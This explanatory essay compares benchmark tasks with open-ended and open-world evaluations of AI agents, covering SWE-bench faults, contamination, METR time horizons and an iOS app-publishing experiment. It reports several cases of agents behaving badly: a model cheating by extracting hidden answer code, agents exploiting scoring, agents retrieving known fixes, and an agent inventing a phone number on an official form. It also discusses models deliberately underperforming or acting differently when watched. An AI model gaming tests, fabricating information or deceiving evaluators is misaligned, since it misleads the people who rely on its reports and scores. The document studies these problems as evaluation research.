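# Evaluating AI models on open-ended goals and on benchmark tasks: what each measures and why the gap matters

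## Bounded tasks and open-ended goals

Evaluating an AI model means giving it something to do and judging what it did. Evaluators usually gave early language models a question to answer. Developers and researchers now also test agents. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, so it can take on a whole job. Test scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

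Suppose an agent buys goods for an online shop. An evaluator could ask it to find the cheapest supplier for 100 units of some product. That task has a right answer, which a short program can check, and it ends when the agent names the supplier. The evaluator could instead give the agent the whole shop and some starting money, and ask it to end the year with as much money as possible, a goal that no bank balance would complete. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets this goal in a simulated Chinese online marketplace. The agent still has to find cheap suppliers, but it also has to decide whether the product is worth selling, whether 100 units is a sensible number, and what to do when nothing is obviously wrong.

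The supplier question is a bounded task because it has a stated specification, a defined end state and a test for success. The year in business is an open-ended goal, which leaves the agent to decide what to do and when it has done enough. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or a fixed environment, with a set scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Most benchmarks consist of bounded tasks, but some, such as E-Commerce Bench, set an open-ended goal.

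### The parts of an evaluation

Every agent evaluation has the same six parts, whichever kind of goal it sets.

The model is the trained system, which takes in text and often images and produces text. To run a shop, it needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and memory around the model and the loop that calls it repeatedly. In E-Commerce Bench, the scaffold supplies eighteen tools for running a shop and room for 20 saved notes. Whenever the running text passes 120,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the scaffold deletes the oldest parts of the agent's history, and the agent loses anything in them that it didn't write down. A test of an agent is therefore always a test of a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. Engineers often call the scaffold an "agent harness", which is different from the "evaluation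 harness" that launches, records and grades the runs.

The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a code repository, a simulated market or the internet. It changes as the agent acts, and the agent may see only part of it. Fan and colleagues hide suppliers' base costs and the exact level of customer demand, so the agent has to learn about both by searching, haggling and selling.

The goal is the instruction given to the agent, and the budget limits what the agent may use in pursuing it. A run stops when the agent judges that it has finished, or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. E-Commerce Bench allows 4,000 turns and ends a run early if the model goes three turns without using a tool. Inside the simulation, the agent has a second budget of ¥100,000 to start with and 600 simulated minutes per working day. A message to suppliers takes 30 of those minutes. The two budgets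 are separate, so an agent can spend its shop money carefully and still run up a large computing bill for the evaluator, or the reverse.

The last element is the verifier, which is the test, rubric or judge that decides whether an output counts as a success. Anthropic sorts verifiers into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a good answer that its designers did not foresee. A language model judge handles free-form work better, but its verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to calibrate them against human ones. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, relies on code. The agent gets a reported problem from a public software project, and its solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

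Evaluators have to decide what any verifier should check. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Anthropic calls the final state of the environment the outcome and the full record of the run the transcript. For a goal like "as much money as possible", the outcome is an amount of money, which the verifier reads directly.

### Four properties that people run together

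Tasks can vary independently in how long, open-ended and realistic they are, and in whether they can be scored automatically, though these properties are easy to conflate.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems through rewards, has standard names for the presence or absence of a finishing state. An episodic task has a terminal state. Hugging Face's *Type of tasks*, a page from a teaching course, gives the example of Super Mario Bros, where an episode begins with a new level and ends when the player dies or gets to the end of it. A continuing task has no terminal state. The difference shows up in the arithmetic, which a set of notes on Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* lays out. In an episodic task the learner's total reward is a plain sum up to the last step:

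G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

With no last step, that sum can grow without limit. One remedy is to shrink later rewards by a factor γ, at least 0 and below 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If every reward is 1, the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The learner can compare two ways of continuing forever because each has a finite value.

Fan and colleagues apply the same division to tests of agents. They classify repairing software as episodic, and trading a portfolio for cumulative return or running a business for its accumulated balance as continuing.

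A task can be open-ended even if its simulation stops after a year. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) separates endings that belong to the task from endings imposed by a time limit. If the aim is good behaviour over an indefinite period, the learner should still count the future value of the state it was in when time ran out. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) repeats the advice for simulated creatures that learn to walk, some of which keep going until a limit of 1,000 steps. By this standard, bankruptcy is a terminal state for a shop, but the end of the simulated year is only a time limit set by the evaluator.

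Adding a deadline to a continuing task can still change which behaviour is best. Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, gives an agent a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the headline score as the money balance at the end. If only that balance counts, an agent that knows the end date should let its stock run down as the year closes, which would be a poor choice for a business that planned to keep operating.

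Some open-ended goals are not continuing tasks. An agent given an unsolved research question will eventually submit a paper and stop, but its instructions don't specify how much evidence is enough.

A task's length, or horizon, is separate from whether it is episodic. EdgeBench, which Fan and colleagues class as episodic, keeps an agent in a single environment for 12 to 72 hours. Length is also measured in units that do not convert into one another. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, uses the time a skilled human would need, while business simulations use simulated days or the agent's own steps. The number of steps in a simulated year also varies. By Fan and colleagues' tally, it is about 500 in YC-Bench, which simulates a startup, and between 3,000 and 6,000 in Vending-Bench 2.

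The same goal can be tested in different settings. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. This is almost the same goal as in Vending-Bench, but with real customers. Some benchmarks fall between the two, with agents that work on the live internet but are still scored by a fixed rule.

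The task does not determine the method of judging either. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), give the example of GDPval, a collection of professional work tasks that OpenAI designed for expert human graders. Many published results come from GDPval-AA, a version that uses the same tasks but has a language model grade the work, so those results are a different kind of evidence from expert grades.

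The table below lists five cases, including two not yet mentioned. In one, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to publish a simple iPhone app. The other is the AI Village, a group of agents that have their own internet-connected computers, share a chat room, and usually get a new goal each Monday (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). Its first goal was to raise as much money for charity as possible (Binksmith, *Introducing the AI Village*).

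| Case | Goal | Finishing state? | Length | Setting | Main way of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported software problem | Yes | One code change | Sandbox | Rule (the project's tests) |
| A METR task | Complete a predefined piece of work | Yes | Counted in skilled human working time | Sandbox | Rule, with log analysis added |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Make as much money as possible | No, only a closing date | One simulated year; 3,000–6,000 steps | Simulation | Rule (final balance) |
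| Publishing an iOS app | Get a simple app into Apple's App Store | Yes, the app is live | Often several days, including Apple's review | Real platform | Published or not, then reading logs |
| The AI Village | Varies; at first, raise as much for charity as possible | Not for the charity goal | Usually a week per goal, four hours each weekday | Real computers, websites and people | Reading transcripts |

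Vending-Bench 2 is a benchmark with an open-ended goal, and the iOS app is a real-world evaluation with a definite end, so dividing tests into "benchmarks" and "realistic open-ended evaluations" misclassifies both.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues use the name "open-world evaluation" for a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, that evaluators run only a few times. They offer five criteria. The first is openness, meaning whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms. The second is complexity and duration, where they look for work that would take a person days or weeks over many interdependent steps. The third is the number of tasks, which should be small enough to allow close inspection. Fourth, humans may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). Fifth,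 evaluators should judge the agent mainly by reading its logs rather than by one average over many runs.

They also place open-world evaluations at the far end of a range with five levels, which Kapoor and colleagues spell out with examples in a longer essay version of the paper:

1. Question-and-answer benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA. These are easy to grade, often because they are multiple choice, which is rarely how anyone uses a model.
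2. Open-ended chat benchmarks such as WildBench, which capture more nuance in short conversations.
3. Outcome-only agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench. The score records whether the agent completed the task and leaves out how.
4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis. METR's time-horizon work belongs here, along with transcript studies by the UK's AI Security Institute. The tasks are still predefined and sandboxed.
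5. Open-world evaluations.

Kapoor and colleagues say that the boundaries blur and that no single criterion settles a case. Where GDPval falls on the range, for example, depends on who grades it. They count two projects as open-world evaluations even though both ran in a sandbox, because each was a single long task that people judged qualitatively. In one, Anthropic's Claude model played a Pokémon game, and in the other, Claude agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run). The use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser was real-world work, but its main purpose was to fix Firefox. Kapoor and colleagues would count such work as an evaluation only if someone has documented the agent's part systematically and in public.

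None of the five criteria concerns whether the goal has a finishing state, so "open-world" and "open-ended" mean different things. Vending-Bench 2 has no finishing state, but it falls short on openness and method because it runs in a simulation and reports one number. The iOS app task fits the criteria well and has a finishing state that anyone with a phone can check. Kapoor and colleagues blur this distinction a little when they describe open-world tasks as ones where success is hard to specify neatly, since the criterion in their own first experiment was whether the app ended up in the store.

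### Validity, elicitation and logs

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Someone who reads a coding score usually wants to know whether the agent is good at software engineering, but the test can only establish that certain checks passed. Kapoor and colleagues object that benchmark scores mix the ability in question with incidental features of the test environment. They think open-world evaluations have less of this problem. Open-ended goals also have a validity problem, because a year-end balance combines bargaining, pricing, bookkeeping and fraud detection in one figure. Fan and colleagues score six capabilities separately for that reason.

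Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. It matters most when the question is what agents can do at all, rather than what they do on an average attempt. More money, better tools and a human to solve CAPTCHAs can all improve performance, but help can also solve part of the problem for the model. For example, programmers have built scaffolds specifically for playing Pokémon, with tools that reduce the model's reliance on its weak vision. Binksmith points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the problem the programmer solved.

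Budgets raise a similar question, and Kirgis and colleagues show that the answer depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. Suppose a token limit stops an agent halfway through a simulated cyberattack. The result is then not a valid measure of the agent's general capacity for such attacks. It is still a valid measure of this model with this scaffold and budget, though it may not predict what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

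Log analysis is the systematic study of a run's inputs, the agent's step-by-step actions, and the run's outputs. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) say it can be used to understand what a model can do and what it tends to do, and to check whether the evaluation worked as intended. Some differences between agents are visible only in the logs. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators, decides against it and answers honestly. Its final answer is identical to that of an agent that never considered deception, so a verifier that checks only outcomes will give both the same score.

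## What a benchmark score measures

Most published comparisons of AI models are based on a single number, the average score over many bounded tasks. What that number measures depends on the tasks, how the model is run and how the verifier scores the results.

### From one task to an average

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the history of 12 open-source Python projects, and a programmer has already written a fix, or patch, for each reported problem. The agent works from the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It never sees the tests used to evaluate its own patch. The first SWE-bench, from 2023, had vague descriptions and tests that rejected good solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

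The score is the share of the 500 tasks that the agent passes. Write pᵢ for the chance that it passes task i in a single attempt. With N tasks, the score estimates

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

A benchmark score measures the expected share of tasks that a model, with a given scaffold and budget, would get past the benchmark's verifier in one attempt. A score of 60% on 500 tasks could mean that the agent always solves 300 of them and never solves the other 200, or that it solves every task six times out of ten. Only repeated runs can tell these cases apart, and anyone who wants to give the agent a particular job needs to know which one applies.

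The 500 tasks all come from public Python projects, and each has tests and a known fix, so they aren't a random sample of software engineering work. Treating them as a random draw from a larger pool gives a score of 80% a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, but that margin doesn't account for the differences between these tasks and software engineering in general.

Verifiers also make mistakes in both directions. Let q be the share of attempts that are really good, a the share of good attempts that the verifier accepts, and b the share of bad attempts that it accepts. The expected score is

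s = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of good work and 20% of bad work. An agent that does good work half the time scores 50%, which happens to be right. But an agent that does good work 10% of the time scores 26%, which is too high, and one that does good work 90% of the time scores 74%, which is too low.

### What benchmarks do well

With a fixed set of tasks and an automatic verifier, anyone can test a new model on the same problems as earlier models without reading its work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) mostly criticizes automatic scoring, but also notes that the tests are reusable, run quickly and need no manual review. This makes it practical to repeat them often enough to show trends that a handful of projects judged by hand could not. For example, on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate of leading models rose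 from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Comparisons between models are valid only if evaluators use the same scaffold for each model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral scaffold. It scored 99.9% with a specialised scaffold that rival developers cannot use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

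Even with a fixed scaffold, a score is more useful for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are. A ten-point gain might come from one new skill that lets a model solve a batch of similar tasks, or from gradual progress on many different ones.

### How a score can overstate ability

Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Reinforcement learning needs an automatic reward, and a benchmark's verifier can supply one. Some platforms, such as Harbor, are already used for both evaluation and training. Even if a developer never trains on the test itself, training on very similar tasks can raise the score by more than it improves performance on work that looks different.

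A model may also have seen the answers in training. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified problem over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The tests for one problem in Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not require. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from Django's later release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible.

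Agents can also look up answers during the run. Researchers at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, examined successful SWE-bench Pro runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of them, the agent had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web, according to a post by the software company Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen much further if the model had needed the retrieved fix in all of those runs, so the model could probably have solved many of those tasks without looking.

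Benchmarks also leave out obstacles found in real work. A coding benchmark ends when the code passes its tests. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, the agent also had to sign the app, put a privacy policy on a web page, fill in Apple's forms and get through Apple's review.

The verifier also checks only part of what people want. In its *Research Update*, METR measured how much this matters by giving 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The projects' own programmers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's work passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of 19 points either way. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, each for a different task, and found none that the project could accept without substantial extra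 work.

Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one didn't properly do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four is a tiny sample. If half of all test-passing solutions were good enough to accept, all four would still be unacceptable about 6% of the time. The two projects also have very high standards, the agent had a basic scaffold, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

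METR (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models on 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% would count as 50%. The automatic score was on average 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' rate before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half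 of the patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The gap may also be growing, since the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. This evidence is weak, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the sample includes only models that led the field at release.

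Someone who read a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real problems" would have greatly overestimated these agents. But METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would usually revise a patch after the first review. Better prompts might fix many of the quality complaints, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

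### How a score can understate ability

An agent that can do the underlying task may still fail a web benchmark because it keeps running into CAPTCHAs. It may also run out of budget. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of Anthropic's C compiler at about $20,000 and their own iPhone app at about $1,000. Those amounts are too high to spend on each of several hundred tasks, so benchmarks with many tasks have to set a much smaller budget for each one.

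Faulty tests are the best-documented issue. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the audited problems had tests or descriptions so faulty that the problems were extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the task description. For example, one patch to a mathematical library had fixed three issues, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three.

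OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing at them, so the 59.4% fault rate applies only to this group. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI had estimated a fault rate of 5% to 10%.

METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, since a patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. But this small sample suggests that repairing the tests would raise scores by less than you would expect from the number of faulty problems.

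Faulty tests also increase the effect of contamination on scores, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply a function name that the tests require but the task description omits. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

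OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after auditing SWE-bench Pro as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks (27.4% of the full set) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and based on their judgments, 249 (34.1% of the full set) were broken.

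Some tests were too strict and some instructions were incomplete or misleading, which can lower scores, but other tests checked so little that an unfinished solution could pass. This last fault was the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Some of the broken tasks are therefore too easy, which helps explain how models could score 80.3% on a benchmark with about 30% of its tasks broken.

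### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon converts results on bounded tasks into a length of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times people with relevant skills on a set of software and reasoning tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

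p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the task length at which p is one half. An 80% horizon is always shorter, and if β is 1, it is a quarter of h.

An 11-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take to complete a task, not how long the agent runs continuously, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). It also does not mean that the agent can do every job that would take a person 11 hours. In its summary of the paper (2025), METR wrote that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between rising capabilities and real-world impact was unclear.

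The *Research Update* shows one reason for that uncertainty. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour. On tasks that averaged 1.3 hours, the model passed the tests 38% of the time, roughly as that horizon would predict, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to use. The horizon was therefore a poor guide to whether anyone could use the model's work.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, exposed a different weakness. METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

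| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

The estimates are far apart because few tasks in the suite are long enough to challenge the model, so a small number of attempts determine where the curve crosses 50%. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

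None of the three methods measures ability alone. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it makes sense only if the model cheats for reasons unrelated to how hard the task is for it. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its competitors partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and partly on the long-term trend.

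METR has since widened its evidence. In September, it used five tasks to help judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It also reports that no model reached the human standard on tasks that call for judgment. Faisal took the task length and growth rate second-hand from the news site The Information, but the growth rate matches an earlier reading of METR's data in *METR Time Horizons*, which put growth at about tenfold a year.

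Critics disagree about whether METR's time horizons are too low or too high. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's suite needs more tasks of 16 hours to five days, and that METR should test models in commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex, which had improved what models could do in practice. On that view, METR's figures may be too low. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks they are far too high as a guide to real work, because tasks that a machine can score tend to be more clear-cut than the work people do.

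OpenAI's internal figures support Naam. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On METR's curve, the success rate is always above 50% for tasks shorter than the horizon. If the horizon for these research tasks were a working week, both figures should have been above 50%.

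The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that their choices may have shifted as the models improved. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users, so no single horizon describes both well.

### The case for benchmarks

Staff at Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, defend benchmarks while accepting many of these criticisms. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski, who develops new benchmarks, discuss whether benchmarks are doomed. One common worry is saturation, when the leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them.

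Burnham thinks a benchmark is informative even if models saturate it on the day it comes out, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. Good benchmarks can also last longer. He estimates that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate, and it was still unsaturated when models trained to reason at length arrived. Adamczewski expects harder benchmarks to cost more, but he thinks the information they provide will also be worth more as AI gets more powerful.

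In Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation. It can run the original and see its output, but not its source code. The difficulty is easy to raise because the same set-up works for a ten-line utility and for software with millions of lines. One program that agents can rebuild has about 16,000 lines, and Adamczewski guesses that rebuilding it would take an unaided engineer several weeks. Progress surprised him, and models saturated many of the early tasks during development. But the specification is extremely precise, so even a perfect score would mainly show what agents can do when told exactly what to build.

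Burnham and Adamczewski differ more on how far a score generalises. Burnham argues that a high score shows an AI can do tasks like those in the benchmark, and that people go wrong when they expect more. For example, GDPval's professional tasks are self-contained, so he thinks success on them would not show that AI can replace a whole job. Adamczewski replies that it's hard to say which tasks count as "like" those in a benchmark. In 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy much more than such models did. He suspects that something about long, real-world tasks is inherently hard to fit into a benchmark.

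Burnham has a point about what a score strictly supports, but his rule is harder to follow than it sounds. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench fixes that passed, even though the tasks came from real projects and a reader could reasonably have thought they tested fixing reported bugs.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes classic benchmarks as short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do but AI can't. It recommends keeping benchmarks but giving up at least one of those features. For outputs that are hard to grade, it suggests using institutions where people already judge one another's work. Official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions, and Epoch proposes similar tests with law reviews, research conferences and short-story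 competitions.

Burnham thinks language models can apply detailed checklists, but he is less sure about having them make loose judgments of quality. He also thinks human graders could be useful if they only decide whether the work is roughly what the customer wanted. Epoch also wants more tests on complete real-world jobs, and expects the old kind of reasoning benchmark to help explain why agents fail at those jobs.

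## How an open-ended evaluation is run and read

Evaluators can test whether an agent can do a complete job by giving it the job. This takes more preparation than running a benchmark, because nobody has written the task, the rules or the verifier in advance. The evaluators have to choose a question, give the agent accounts and a budget, rehearse, and decide how much help to offer. Then they run the task, monitor it, read the logs and write a report.

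The iPhone app experiment by Kapoor and colleagues is a good example of these steps because they documented each one. It was the first experiment in CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project in which 17 researchers from universities, government, industry and civil society plan to run open-world evaluations regularly. The agent built a simple app and submitted it to Apple in 45 minutes, waited 10 days for approval, and got the app into the App Store.

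### Choosing the question

Evaluators first need to say which ability they are testing and what success would show. Two well-known projects from early 2026 left this unclear, and people drew opposite conclusions from them.

In January, Wilson Lin at Cursor had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents write a web browser from scratch. They ran for a week and used about 3 billion tokens, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate cost between $10,000 and $50,000. At first the agents had no hierarchy, and only two or three of them did effective work until Lin reorganised them. They produced more than a million lines of code and a browser that could display simple websites.

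In February, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write the C compiler mentioned earlier, which took two weeks. The compiler passed 99% of a set of stress tests made for GCC, a long-established free compiler. It could also compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), several large programs and the game Doom.

Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days. Critics compared the compiler with what a competent compiler engineer would produce and found it poor. It was less efficient than GCC with all optimisations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines, fixing a bug tended to break something that already worked. One user complained that the compiler, as supplied, failed on "hello world", the tiny program that beginners write first. Users of Cursor's browser reported that the standard build script produced errors or a welcome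 page that hung.

Both sides could be right about the facts. The two projects are strong evidence that agents can work productively for days on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people could rely on. Kapoor and colleagues think that a clear statement of which claim the results were supposed to support would have prevented some of the argument. It would not have answered the critics, who had good reason to care about quality.

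In their own experiment, the researchers asked an agent for a simple app and defined success as publication in the App Store. They chose this measure because many tests already cover writing code, but few cover the slow, bureaucratic steps that come after it. They also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated unavoidable interventions from those caused by the agent's own limitations.

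They also had a practical reason to ask, because if an agent could do all this almost alone, spammers could use agents to flood the store.

### Accounts, budget and rehearsal

The evaluation ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can operate a web browser and supports long-running tasks. Kapoor and colleagues left OpenClaw's settings mostly alone so that the result would resemble what an ordinary user could expect. However, they had the scaffold wake the agent every 5 minutes, instead of the default 30, to check for news from Apple, and this change turned out to be expensive.

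The agent got its own virtual Mac, with permission to control almost everything on it. It also got an Apple developer account, a Gmail account for writing to Apple, and an account on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, where it could also host the app's privacy policy. Setup took the team about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees.

The team accepted OpenClaw's known security risks because they wanted to find out the most an agent could do. A company might well refuse to run OpenClaw with the same permissions, so an ability seen in this kind of test may take a while to come into wide use.

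The team then held two dry runs, which exposed bugs in the scaffold that would have spoiled the real attempt. Rehearsal is one advantage of a one-off evaluation. Benchmark designers often discover faults after publication, when a stronger model finds a shortcut nobody anticipated. They then have to change the benchmark and rerun the older models, or give up comparing them with newer ones.

But these rehearsals stopped before the agent contacted Apple, because the team didn't want to fill the review queue with test submissions. As a result, the evaluation itself was the first full test of the submission process.

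### Telling the agent about the test

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo have documented it.

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being evaluated. They doubted they could hide this from a capable model for long, especially since they publish their plans and a future agent might find them on the web. Telling the agent also let them explain the rules. They would judge it on how often it needed avoidable human help, but it was free to hand obstacles such as CAPTCHAs to a human. Without that explanation, the agent might have avoided asking for help even when it should have, and the test would have underestimated what it could do.

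Their main argument is that an agent's awareness of being tested hardly matters when the question is about ability. An agent that gets an app into the App Store has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. This seems right for successes but is less convincing for failures, because an agent that knows it is being tested could in principle do badly on purpose.

The argument does not apply to conduct. To judge whether an agent is honest, an evaluator needs to know how it behaves in ordinary use. An agent that behaves well when it knows that people will examine its work might still behave badly when it thinks nobody is looking.

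The instructions can also change the agent's behavior directly, and may have done so in this experiment. Apple's review form had a field for a phone number. The agent could have asked the team for one, but it made up a number of the kind reserved for fiction. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their framing encouraged this, because they had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

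The invented number shows that the agent may make up information on an official form when given these instructions, but it is unknown how often it would do so for an ordinary customer. Ordinary customers don't usually announce an evaluation, but many do tell their agents not to ask them questions.

### Deciding which help to allow

Kapoor and colleagues let people clear incidental obstacles, which is feasible when an evaluation has a single task but not when a benchmark has hundreds and would need a person standing by for each one.

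The evaluators test what agents can do in favourable conditions because they want an early warning. Something that is possible today with a little help may soon be common without it.

It is hard to tell which obstacles are incidental and how much the person contributed. In a March 2026 experiment, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both agents failed and submitted solutions that exploited the scoring. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and the trained network could handle multi-step computations that had not appeared in its training. Claude Code did much of the work in the guided version, but "Claude Code can do this" would be a misleading summary because it produced a real solution only with guidance.

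Help can also come from work that people did before the run. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, in about a week and for about $1,100. According to his write-up, the new version covered 94% of the original's features. But the agent could check its work against Next.js's extensive existing tests, and much of the new version's functionality came from existing software it was built on. A list of interventions during the run would leave out both the tests and the software because people had written them beforehand.

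### The run

In its first 45 minutes, the agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. It spent most of the rest of the run waiting.

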